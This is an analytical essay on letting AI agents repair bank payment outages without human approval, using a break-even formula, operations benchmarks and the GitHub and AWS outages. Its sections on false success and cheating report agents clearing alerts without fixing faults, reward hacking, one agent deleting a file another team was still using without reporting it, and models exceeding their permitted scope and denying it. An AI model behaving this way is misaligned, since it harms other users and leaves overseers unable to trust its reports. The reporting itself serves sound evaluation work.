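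The November incident closely resembles the faulty payment release. An update had changed the format of some log entries, and the component that wrote them began to use far too much processing capacity. T2 slowed down from 16:00. *Operational matters* (Körner, 2026) reports that operators stopped the process responsible at 20:05 and restarted the system's scheduler at 20:50. The repair was simple once they knew what to stop. It is not public how much of the four hours they spent finding the cause and how much they spent getting permission to act. *Update on T2 operations* (Debeaumont, 2025) records that in May the same operators recovered from a hardware fault with a failover in 1 hour and 53 minutes.

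TIPS, which settles instant payments, provides the strongest evidence in the table for repair without human intervention. The ECB credits a "self-healing mechanism" with ending all six interruptions within three minutes, before most engineers could have responded, but does not describe it as an AI agent. The faults were small and the system was built to recover from them, so a comparison with T2 would be unfair. When T2 failed in February, TIPS was partly disrupted for about an hour.

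Without separate figures for approval time, banks should also be careful with vendors' claims of faster recovery. If a vendor says its agent halved a customer's recovery time, most of the saving may have come from faster diagnosis, which the customer could have had while still approving every repair. Only the time saved by dropping approval supports the third premise.

How much time an agent saves by not waiting for approval also depends on the kind of fault. About 29% of the major EU incidents in 2025 began with a failure at another company, which often neither the bank's engineers nor its agent can repair. But Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) quotes an official as saying that 38% of the major incidents that banks report relate to IT changes. A software update also caused two T2 outages in the summer of 2026, the second of which lasted less than an hour, according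 to PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. After a bad change, one obvious repair is to undo it, and an agent could have the reversal ready within minutes. Waiting for approval could then account for much of the remaining outage.

### The break-even rule

With a few numbers, a bank can say what "well enough" means. Suppose the agent has a repair ready.

- d is the delay if it waits for approval.
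- p is the chance that the repair is harmful.
- h is the share of harmful repairs that the reviewer would stop.
- L is the extra outage that a harmful repair causes.

If the agent acts alone, harmful repairs add p × L to the outage on average. If it waits, every incident lasts d longer, but only the harmful repairs that get past the reviewer do damage, so the average addition is d + (1 − h) × p × L. Acting alone is better when

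p × L < d + (1 − h) × p × L

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

h × p × L < d

The left side is the average outage the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the outage the review causes. The break-even value of p is d / (h × L). If review delays a repair by 10 minutes, the reviewer stops half of the harmful repairs, and each harmful repair causes 200 minutes of outage, the break-even value is 10 / (0.5 × 200), or 10%. If each harmful repair causes two days of outage, it falls to about 0.7%.

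| Extra outage from a harmful repair (L) | d = 10 min, h = 50% | d = 30 min, h = 50% | d = 10 min, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33% | 100% | 19% |
| 200 minutes | 10% | 30% | 5.6% |
| 1 day | 1.4% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 days | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

A longer wait raises the error rate that a bank can accept, so the same agent might reasonably act alone at 3:00, when the engineer is asleep, and ask first at 15:00. L matters more than anything else in the table, and it is very large for some repairs because they destroy data or spread the failure. A bank therefore needs a separate error rate for each type of repair, along with an estimate of the damage that type can do. The rate of invalid repairs that Qi and colleagues measured is not p, since an invalid repair may be useless without doing damage.

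If a careless reviewer approves everything, h is zero and the rule always favours letting the agent act alone, because a review that stops nothing only adds delay. But the rule compares only two options, letting the agent act alone and having a reviewer approve its repairs. If p × L is large and the reviewers are careless, both options are bad, and the bank should get better reviewers or have engineers make the repair themselves.

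### What the rule leaves out

The rule measures all harm in minutes of outage. This works poorly near a deadline, when a ten-minute delay can become a day's delay, and for repairs that do something worse than prolong the outage, such as paying people twice. A bank can use money or some other measure of harm instead of minutes without changing the form of the rule. The harm from the reviewer's delay then depends on the time of day, and the harm from a bad repair may have little to do with how long the service was down. Both are much harder to estimate than minutes of outage.

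The rule leaves out the good repairs that reviewers refuse. On 27 February 2025 the crisis managers in effect did this for most of a day. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good repairs and each refusal adds two hours to the outage. Review then adds up to six minutes per incident on average to the ten-minute wait. With L at 200 minutes and h at 50%, the break-even error rate rises from 10% to about 15%, so in this respect the rule is too strict with the agent.

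Nobody knows p exactly, and the rule requires the most precise estimate where there is the least evidence. If a bank has seen an agent make about 29 repairs of one type in a row without causing harm, it can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of harmful repairs of that type is below 10%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.7%, it needs to have seen about 430. The nine British banks together reported only 158 incidents in 26 months, with many different causes. A bank can also learn from tests and from its many smaller faults, but it would have to assume that the agent does as well in a severe outage as in those, and that the rate stays the same when the vendor updates the model or the bank changes its systems.

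### Rare disasters and average savings

Critics of no-touch repair can accept this arithmetic and still object that banks should not decide by averages. A bank that has 200 incidents a year and saves ten minutes on each by letting its agent act alone would save about 33 hours a year. A single harmful repair that a reviewer would have stopped, and that takes two days to put right, would cancel the savings from 288 incidents, or nearly a year and a half.

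The rule already allows for this in principle, because L is an average that includes the disasters. In practice, a bank that has not yet had a disaster will tend to leave them out. If 99 of every 100 harmful repairs lose 20 minutes and the other loses a week, the true average is about two hours. A bank that has seen only the 20-minute kind will set L at 20 minutes. With d at ten minutes and h at 50%, it will conclude that the agent may act alone however often it is wrong, when the correct limit on its error rate is about 17%.

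Even a correct average may be the wrong measure to use. A two-day outage probably does more harm than 288 ten-minute delays, because people can put off a purchase for ten minutes but may run out of food or miss a rent payment in two days. Similarly, under British regulation, a year of slightly shorter incidents doesn't excuse one that far exceeds a bank's impact tolerance.

Defenders reply that a bank can choose which repairs the agent may make alone. If the agent may restart only one payment server out of twenty, and must then wait and check, that repair alone seems unlikely to cause two days of disruption. They also argue that waiting can be disastrous. The T2 outage grew from a hardware fault into a day of missed payments while people waited to act. If a bank can tolerate an outage of four hours, a ten-minute wait that begins after three hours and fifty-five minutes takes it past the limit.

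The reply about limits is much stronger than the reply about waiting, but it defends repair without approval only for actions whose worst outcome the bank can bound in advance. The reply about waiting would justify letting an agent make riskier repairs only if the agent could tell a broken disk from a corrupt database more reliably than the crisis managers could.

### Faster diagnosis may be enough

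An agent that investigates and proposes a repair, but leaves the decision to an engineer, might bring most of the benefit with much less of the risk. The four-hour diagnosis in Sandery's account of a bad night at CBA allows a rough estimate. Suppose an agent starts at the alarm and finds the cause in 20 minutes. The first engineer logs in 30 minutes after the alarm, spends five minutes reading the proposal and approves it. The repair then begins after 35 minutes instead of 240. An agent acting alone would have begun it after 20 minutes, so the agent that waits for approval saves 205 of the 220 minutes that no-touch repair would save.

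Research on incidents gives this objection some support. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of thirty incidents, describes how engineers struggled to investigate when the information they needed was scattered across tools. *FixItFlow* (2026) reports statistical evidence from severe incidents at Microsoft that good troubleshooting guides shorten the time to mitigation. Both problems concern what engineers know, and an agent with read-only access can help with both.

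For an easy fault, by contrast, nearly all of the gain comes from not waiting. Suppose that the agent recognises a crashed program within a minute, and that an engineer would have recognised it within five minutes of logging in. An unaided engineer would start the repair after 35 minutes, an engineer with a proposal to approve might start it after 32, and an agent acting alone would start it after one. Easy faults are also those for which a bank is most likely to have a long record of the same repair working. The case for acting without approval is therefore strongest for quick, familiar repairs at night, many of which a fixed script could also make.

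A bank could also shorten the wait for approval. If it paid an engineer to stay awake, or let one approve repairs from a phone, d might fall to two minutes. With L at 200 minutes and h at 50%, acting alone would then be the better choice only if fewer than 2% of the agent's repairs were harmful. This assumes that an engineer with only two minutes, and perhaps only a phone, would still stop half of the harmful repairs.

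## How often agents repair the right thing

To use the break-even rule, a bank needs to know what share of an agent's repairs do harm. None of the main public tests reports that number. They report how often agents succeed, and success can mean four different things:

- The agent finds the cause of the fault.
- It chooses a repair that removes the fault.
- It makes the repair without damaging anything else.
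- It reports truthfully whether the repair worked.

An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. In the payment incident, it could correctly identify the 14:00 release as the cause but respond by giving the servers more memory. It could also interrupt thousands of payments by restarting every server at once, and then report that service had recovered.

Researchers run these tests by deliberately breaking something in a demonstration system, such as a small web shop or a train-booking site. *Cloud-OpsBench* and *ORCA-bench* test only diagnosis, while *MicroRemed* gives the agent the diagnosis and tests the repair. AIOpsLab, on which Yang and colleagues tested AOI, sets separate tasks for diagnosis and repair. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the same agent has to do both on a running system.

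| Test | Date | Cause | Repair | Side effects | Truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MicroRemed* | November 2025 | Given | Yes | No | No |
| *Cloud-OpsBench* | March 2026, since revised | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIOpsLab, as used by Yang and colleagues | March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| *SREGym* | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| *ORCA-bench* | July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
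| *SRE-Marathon* | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recorded, not scored |

"Partly" means the test checks whether services work at the end, but does not count harm the agent did during the repair.

### Finding the cause

*Cloud-OpsBench* tests agents on 754 faults of 57 types that researchers caused in a web shop and a train-booking site. The researchers recorded what the diagnostic tools showed, and agents query that recording, so every model gets the same evidence. An agent must name both the faulty component and the type of fault, choosing from lists of permitted answers. Of the eleven models tested, GLM-5.1 scored highest on the shop, with 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on the booking site, with 68%. The average scores were 59% on the shop and 49% on the booking site.

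Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of fault. On the booking site, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which involve poor performance. Qwen3.5-Plus scored best on the hard faults, at 29%. Easy faults tend to produce an explicit error message, while a slow payment service may not produce one.

GPT-5 also often reached the right diagnosis without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. This happened in 33% of the shop cases, or nearly half of those it diagnosed correctly. For example, an agent might see that a service cannot find the programs it should send traffic to, and conclude that their labels do not match without reading the labels on those programs. A bank that allowed repairs only on complete evidence would block repairs in these correctly diagnosed cases, but without that rule the agent could act on unconfirmed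 diagnoses.

Other tests show the same gap. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Zhao and colleagues report that agents named the right service in 76% of cases. The agents could support the answer with a verified chain of cause and effect in only 61.5% of cases, and found every root cause in 20.7%. *ORCA-bench* gives coding agents 1,079 tasks of the kind an on-call engineer faces. Zhao and colleagues report that the agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases, and that giving them source code changed every score. A bank that doesn't give its agent source code therefore cannot assume it will get the published results.

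*SREGym* has 90 problems, to which the researchers can add distractions: small disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, each three times per problem. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, found the cause most often when it used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 72.6% of runs without distractions and 62.6% with them. The other combinations also did worse with distractions. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit the distraction they were investigating. A bank's systems produce small disturbances all day, so the lower figure is more useful for banks.

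In one *SREGym* problem, a disk occasionally fails to read data. Claude Code and STRATUS attributed the failures to the application in every run, and neither suggested checking the disk. The managers of the T2 system made a similar mistake in February 2025, when they suspected the database instead of the storage hardware. The *SREGym* result gives no reason to expect that an agent would have diagnosed the T2 failure better, although one laboratory problem is not enough to tell.

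### Choosing a repair that works

*MicroRemed* tests whether an agent can repair a fault that has already been diagnosed. It gives the agent the name of the failed service and the type of fault, runs the repair script that the agent writes, and checks whether the fault has gone. Of the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Plus did best, repairing 38.9% of faults when it could inspect the system and try again once. No model repaired 50% of faults on any of the three demonstration systems, even at the easiest level.

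That score is a poor guide to repairs in a bank. *MicroRemed* causes most of its faults with an external tool that, for example, overloads a processor. Clark and colleagues object that an agent can end such a fault only by stopping the tool, which is not a repair anyone would make in production. The objection does not apply to the configuration errors, which the researchers create by editing real settings that an agent can correct. The score also comes from 2025 models.

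Yang and colleagues found that a model can be much better at repairing faults than at explaining them. On AIOpsLab, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed ten of the 13 repair tasks but only two of the 13 tasks that required it to identify the root cause. They conclude that the model recognises situations in which a standard remedy, such as a restart or a rollback, usually works. Each task changes the score by almost eight percentage points, but a gap of eight tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

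The researchers' own system, AOI, uses a small model that a company can run on its own computers. It solved 66.3% of all 86 tasks in at least one of five attempts, and averaged 38.6% across the five. On the repair tasks alone, it solved 46.2% in at least one attempt and averaged 23.1%. The average is the relevant figure when an agent acts without human approval, because the first attempt at a live repair changes the system, so a bank cannot make five attempts and keep the best.

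Of the 86 tasks, 29 remained unsolved in every configuration that Yang and colleagues tried. They see this as useful because a bank could send faults of those types straight to a person. But the bank would have to know the type of fault before the agent acts, and the agent's difficulties include identifying the fault.

*SREGym* lets researchers compare diagnosis and repair in the same run. An automated judge marks the diagnosis against a checklist, and a separate program checks whether the fault is gone and users' requests succeed again.

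| Agent and model | Found the cause | Repaired the fault | Both | Both, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

With Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the faults, but it both correctly diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%. So about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. For Claude Code, the share was about a fifth. Sometimes a familiar remedy worked even though the agent had misunderstood the fault. In other cases, the agent saw that the failure persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. STRATUS needed 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

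Failed repair attempts are harmless in a laboratory, but in a bank each one is another change to a system that is already failing. A score of 78.5% doesn't show how many failed attempts the agent made. STRATUS can undo a failed attempt before it tries again, which Clark and colleagues credit for its high repair rate, but this only helps when the changes can be undone.

A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a repair either. Agents that had found the cause fixed the fault in 68% to 89% of runs. Qi and colleagues measured a lower rate, about six in ten, perhaps partly because *SREGym* lets agents try again.

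Agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. *SREGym* includes 34 problems from older tests and 13 that involve hardware faults, several simultaneous failures or metastable failures, which are overloads that sustain themselves. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of the older problems but 17.9% of the new kinds. Claude Code did so for 60.8% of the older problems and 28.2% of the new kinds. No agent identified both of the conditions that combined to cause the metastable failures. A bank that judged an agent by its record on routine faults would therefore overestimate how well it would perform in a severe outage.

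### Many faults at once

Most tests give the agent one fault at a time and tell it that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* puts the agent in charge of a running system for 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive in the first 60 minutes, and on average about six are active at once. Every two minutes, the agent reads the alerts and decides what to do. Many of the faults come from bad releases or settings that passed basic checks, as the payment release did.

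For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for grouping the right alerts into an incident, another third if it then names the faulty service and what is wrong with it, and the last third if it then repairs the fault. The final score is the average, scaled to 100. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The best, which scored 41.3, used fixed rules to group alerts and the model Kimi K2.5 to diagnose faults and plan repairs. The second best, a fixed script with no language model, scored 33.5.

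Almost all of these points came from grouping and diagnosis. The fixed script repaired the largest share of faults, at 2.4%. Across all the main runs, agents completed all three stages for only three faults.

The test is much harsher than normal operations at a bank. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes before the test removes it, and later repairs don't count. When Tian and colleagues gave a simple agent only five faults and left each in place until the end of the run, it repaired half of them. With ten faults it repaired 18%, and under the full load it repaired 0.6%. The lighter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. Still, an agent will probably do worse when many things fail together, which is also when engineers have the least time to check its work.

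The agents that acted usually changed the right service but applied the wrong remedy. The simple agent took 46 actions under full load, and 44 of them were aimed at faults it never repaired. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service that was trying to start from a release that did not exist. The service needed a rollback, but Claude Code first tried two changes to the settings and then a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It rolled the service back two minutes before the test removed the fault, which was too late for the service to recover.

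### Side effects

*SRE-Marathon* also comes closest to measuring harm, by counting actions outside the services a fault could have affected. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the simple agent made 35% of its changes outside those services, while several other methods made none there. No agent attempted a prohibited operation, such as reading protected passwords.

A second measure compares the number of users' failed or slow requests with the number in a run without an agent. When Kimi K2.5 read a few records and wrote a single plan, users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than with no agent. At the other end of the range, one method using GPT-5.6 Luna reduced such requests by 23%.

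These differences are less reliable than they look. The ORBIT agent never changed anything in the system, so it should have scored the same as no agent. Yet its users had 7% fewer bad requests with one model and 1% fewer with the other, so a difference of several points can arise by chance. Another method made five changes in three runs and ended with 24% more bad requests. The changes may have done damage, or the runs may have gone badly by chance. Tian and colleagues compared each result with only one run without an agent, which is too few to tell.

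The break-even rule uses the harm per repair, but this measure gives the harm per run, combined with the benefit of the repairs that worked. To measure the harm per repair, researchers would have to repeat the same fault many times with and without the agent's repair, which is feasible on a demonstration system.

### How far the scores have aged

None of these results comes from the best models available in December 2026. Clark and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed. Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna partly for their price, and note that neither was the most capable model available.

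A better model can make a large difference. In *SREGym*, STRATUS both diagnosed and repaired twice as many faults with Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5. But results also depend on the rest of the system. The best method in *SRE-Marathon* scored 41.3 with Kimi K2.5 and 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna, while some other methods did better with GPT-5.6 Luna. To learn how a current model would perform, a bank has to test it inside the product it plans to use.

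### False success

An agent sometimes silences an alarm or makes a health check pass without fixing the fault. Restarting the faulty payment release has this effect, though it involves no deception by the agent.

An agent can pass some tests by clearing the alert without correcting the defect. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop that keeps restarting programs passes eight of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older test set, this way. In both ITBench and AIOpsLab, the program that causes the fault also runs where an agent can find it and switch it off. *SREGym* hides that program and checks the running system instead of the alerts. *MicroRemed* checks only the fault it caused, so an agent could pass by relieving an overloaded processor in a way that stops the service from doing useful work.

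*SRE-Marathon* has a better safeguard. The agent gets no credit if a restart makes a service healthy but the fault returns while the test is still applying it. The fixed script shows why this matters, because it marks an incident as resolved once its action has gone through, even if the service hasn't recovered. Only four of its 179 actions hit the faulty service in a fault that was later repaired. An engineer reading its incident list would have been badly misled about the system. The script didn't use a language model, so a bank's older automation can have the same weakness.

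False success can do more damage than a repair that visibly fails. A visible failure leaves the alarm on and someone gets a call, but if the agent wrongly closes the incident, nobody investigates until the fault returns. Wrongly closed incidents also corrupt the bank's records. Three restarts of the payment service could be recorded as three short incidents, each quickly repaired, when there was one long incident that the agent never fixed. The average time to recovery would fall, and the agent's record of safe repairs would grow. If the bank then used that record to estimate the agent's error rate, it would underestimate the rate and give the agent more freedom.

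To avoid this, a bank can count a repair as successful only if the same fault does not return within a set period, such as a day. The bank would then learn the true success rate more slowly.

### How often agents cheat

An agent may also appear to succeed by breaking the rules of its task. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the job. The safety company Gray Swan began publishing reward hacking rates for current models on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

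OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. For Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

At least one scenario resembles IT operations, where full disks often cause incidents and deleting files is a common repair. Someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. In one run, Faisal writes, the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success. Because Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent developers from training models on them, outsiders cannot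 tell how many of the other scenarios concern IT operations.

A bank should not put these rates into the break-even rule, because the scenarios give agents a chance to cheat that many incidents would not, and some kinds of cheating would not prolong an outage. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a bank should find out which model its supplier uses and whether the supplier can switch models without notice.

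Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is not a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted it as cheating when a model went beyond the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute used an automated monitor to read the record of each run, and warns that the monitor may have missed some cases. Because the tasks were in cybersecurity, the results may not carry over to repairs. Still, evidence that a payment service has recovered should come from measurements the agent cannot change, such as the number of payments customers complete.

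### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by how close it comes to showing that an agent would shorten a bank's outages. A test on a demonstration system cannot show this, though it can show which agent is more accurate.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Proposed a design | The design is feasible |
| E1 | Tested a system on prepared data or on faults they caused | How accurate it is compared with others |
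| E2 | Replayed records of real incidents | How it handles a realistic mix of faults, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Deployed it, or had engineers try it | People use it |
| E4 | Compared recovery and harm in live operation | It improves the outcome |

All six tests above provide E1 evidence. A grade applies only to the part of a system that the researchers evaluated. If a supplier's software collects data in a thousand live systems, but the supplier has tested the software's diagnoses only on old records, the diagnoses have E2 evidence at best.

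Zhao and colleagues also graded the 22 research systems in their audit, only two of which could make changes on their own. Twelve of the 22 have some E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. The evidence for the two that make changes is limited. In one study, 20 on-call engineers used Nissist on five incidents, which is E3. STRATUS has only laboratory tests, which are E1. Its designers argue that a failed repair will leave the system no worse than before, as long as nobody else changes the system at the same time, every change can be fully undone, and the risk of each step stays within a limit. Nobody has measured whether those conditions hold in production.

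The audit found no E4 evidence for any system built on a language model. In the wider literature, Zhao and colleagues found one E4 result, for an older system called Narya. Narya predicts failures in a cloud provider's machines and acts early to protect the customers' programs running on them. Its developers were able to compare outcomes in live operation over 15 months because Narya chooses from a small set of actions and its results are easy to measure.

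A bank could run a similar comparison for one type of repair by choosing at random which incidents the agent handles alone and which wait for approval, then comparing recovery times and damage. Collecting enough cases would take months for very common faults, but many years for severe outages.

### What banks and suppliers report

Reports from live use rarely meet that standard. CBA's AWS agent only investigates, so the bank's experience is evidence only about diagnosis. The baseline for comparison is a typical night call, as Sandery described it at the supplier's own conference. To show how much the agent helps, the bank would have to compare similar incidents with and without it. CBA's automatic repairs of known faults are little evidence of an agent's judgement, because people chose the response in advance.

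The ECB's figures for its instant-payment system, TIPS, are better evidence of repair in a live system, but the ECB measured them itself and did not compare them with figures for similar faults repaired by people. TIPS is also designed to recover from a few expected faults, so it is closer to Narya than to an agent that investigates unfamiliar ones.

Suppliers have begun to use public tests. Clark and colleagues report that the monitoring company Datadog and the makers of the coding agent Devin used *SREGym* when they released their incident products. A public test is better evidence than a customer's testimonial because others can repeat it. The results are still E1 evidence, and a supplier that develops its product against a public set of problems may do better on those problems than on a customer's faults.

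American Banker reported that bank security teams' gains came from drafting and linking evidence, not from autonomous response. The finding applies only indirectly to payment incidents, because security teams deal with attacks, and the right response to an attack may differ from the repair of a broken release. But Zhao and colleagues cite studies of live IT operations that agree with it, attributing much of an agent's advantage to the evidence it gathers. An agent can gather that evidence with read-only access.

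## Repairs that cannot be undone, and repairs that spread the failure

A wrong repair does far more damage if the bank cannot undo it. In the break-even rule, that damage is L, the extra outage from a harmful repair. Restarting the wrong server loses a few minutes, but if an agent sends thousands of payments twice, the bank has to ask the recipients to return the extra money.

### What it takes to undo a repair

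A bank needs to judge how reversible a repair is by how much time, which records and whose cooperation it would take to restore the earlier state. This is stricter than the test engineers tend to use, which is whether a command exists that reverses the change. The table ranks seven common repairs by the stricter test, from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Repair | What restoring the earlier state takes | What the bank may not get back |
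|---|---|---|
| Adding capacity | Removing the extra servers | The cost of running them |
| Restarting a service | Usually nothing, once the program is running again | Requests in progress, and the contents of memory |
| Blocking traffic | Lifting the block | Payments it turned away in the meantime |
| Rolling back a release | Reinstalling the newer release | Data that one version wrote and the other cannot read |
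| Database failover | Comparing the two copies, merging them and switching back | Records that conflict with each other |
| Replaying a payment queue | Asking other banks and their customers to return duplicates | Whatever they do not return |
| Editing ledger data | The old values, and a list of everything that has used the new ones | Decisions that people and programs based on the wrong balance |

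The order holds for ordinary cases, but circumstances can move a repair several places. Adding payment servers does harm if each one opens new connections to a ledger already at its limit. A rollback becomes much harder to undo if the release also changed the database format. Ledger edits come last because overwriting a balance can destroy the only record of what it should have been, while a replay at least leaves a record of every extra payment. Accountants avoid this by correcting a mistake with a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

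Repairs also become harder to undo over time. A bank that switches to a standby database and switches back five seconds later may have a few hundred new records to move back. After an hour, it has hundreds of thousands, and customers have acted on them. L therefore depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. An agent that wrongly reports success adds to the harm of the bad repair by delaying its discovery until it is harder to undo.

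An undo function like the one in STRATUS suits the repairs near the top of the table, which change only things inside the system the agent controls. It does not help with a payment that has reached another bank.

### A replay that pays twice

Once a transfer between banks has settled, it is final, and the sending bank cannot reverse it even if its own software made a mistake. This rule lets people safely hand over goods in return for a payment. The sending bank can ask the receiving bank to help recover the money, but the recipient may dispute the claim or may already have spent the money.

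This makes it dangerous to replay a stalled queue of work. Replaying is the usual repair, and it means sending every unfinished item again. Suppose a bank sends 100 payments a second to a payment network, and the connection fails for ten minutes. For the first 30 seconds, payments still reach the network but its replies are lost. After that, no payments get out. When the connection returns, the bank has 60,000 payments without a confirmation. Other banks have already credited 3,000 of them to the recipients and the other 57,000 never left, but the bank's own records don't show which are which.

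An agent that replays the whole queue makes 57,000 late payments correctly and 3,000 payments twice. If the average payment is £150, the bank has sent out £450,000 too much. If recipients return nine-tenths of it, £45,000 is still missing. If each duplicate takes 15 minutes of staff time, the bank also spends 750 hours on letters and phone calls. If the ledger has also recorded the second debit, some payers will be short of money until the bank corrects their accounts, and their next rent payment may fail.

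By the usual measures, this repair is a success, because the queue is empty and the alarm has cleared. Even a payment count that the agent cannot alter would look healthy, since the number of completed payments is higher than it should be. A better check compares the bank's list with the network's record of the payments it received. If that takes 20 minutes, it delays 57,000 payments by that long and prevents all 3,000 duplicates.

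To prevent a replay from paying people twice, each payment can carry a unique reference, so that the receiver can ignore a second copy with the same reference. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. This defence fails if the replay gives each payment a new reference, which is an easy mistake for an agent that writes its own commands. It also fails if the receiver keeps references for a limited time and the replay comes after that. A bank therefore cannot class "replay the queue" as safe or unsafe without knowing which queue, which command and how old the payments are.

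### Two databases that both accept changes

A failover carries a related risk because a bank's standby database often receives changes after a short delay. Suppose a customer has £100 and withdraws £80, and the main site loses its connection before it has copied the withdrawal. The standby site takes over with a balance of £100 and allows another £80 withdrawal. Each copy of the database then contains a withdrawal that the other lacks. The bank cannot discard either copy, because both withdrawals happened, and merging them leaves the customer £60 overdrawn on an account that should not have allowed it.

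GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a failure of this kind at the company, which stores code for millions of programmers. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, during routine work to replace failing network equipment, GitHub's main data centre on the East Coast of the United States lost its connection to the nearby network hub for 43 seconds. By the time the connection came back, Orchestrator, the program that manages GitHub's databases, had begun switching them to the West Coast, and the company's applications started to record all new changes there.

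The East Coast databases still contained a few seconds of changes that had not been copied to the West Coast. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 such changes. By the time engineers understood the situation, the West Coast databases had accepted more than half an hour of new changes. Switching back would have lost those, while staying on the West Coast left the earlier changes only in the East Coast databases. The site was also unusable for many people because the East Coast applications could not work with the delay of sending database requests across the continent.

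GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a longer outage. Engineers spent hours restoring several terabytes from backups, then waited for dozens of additional copies to catch up. The copies fell further behind as users in Europe and then America started work, and users whose requests reached one of them saw information that was hours old. When the databases were back in sync, more than five million notifications to other companies' systems were waiting to be sent. Replaying a queue can lose items as well as duplicate them, and when GitHub began to process this one, it found that its software had dropped about 200,000 notifications because they had passed an internal time limit.

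Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break that started it. GitHub reported that it ultimately lost no user data, though engineers were still reconciling the stranded changes by hand nine days later. Some changes no longer needed reconciling because users had noticed they were missing and made them again. In a payment system, customers who did the same could pay twice.

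GitHub found that Orchestrator had behaved as configured, and that the configuration allowed a switch that the applications could not support. The company then changed the settings to prevent such switches between regions. No AI was involved, but an AI agent with the same permission and the same lack of information about the applications could have made the same switch.

The incident also shows that the break-even rule is incomplete, because it counts the delay from waiting for approval but not the chance that the fault clears up in the meantime. GitHub's connection was working again before its monitoring raised the first alert, so a person asked to approve the failover would have found nothing left to repair. Suppose 30% of faults clear up on their own during a ten-minute wait, after five minutes on average. With L at 200 minutes and a reviewer who stops half of the harmful repairs, the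 highest error rate at which a bank should let the agent act alone falls from 10% to about 6.5%, because waiting now avoids some repairs. A bank can get much of this benefit without a reviewer by having the agent pause and check again before doing anything drastic.

Banks can prevent two databases from diverging by confirming a payment only after both sites have recorded it. Every payment then takes slightly longer, and if the connection between the sites breaks, the bank has to either stop accepting payments or confirm payments that only one site has recorded. Banks can also ensure that the old site has stopped accepting changes before the new one starts, but this is hard to verify when the connection to the old site has failed.

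### Automatic processes in conflict

GitHub's failover responded to a real fault, but the AWS outage of October 2025 began when two automatic processes doing routine maintenance interfered with each other. Programs reach the AWS database DynamoDB through a published list of internet addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly writes a new version of this list, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, install it. AWS runs three so that the work continues if one fails.

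That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a faster Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The fast Enactor then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes lists that are many versions out of date, and deleted the list that had just gone live. This left DynamoDB's main entry without any addresses and in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from installing a fresh list. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand about two and a half hours after the outage began.

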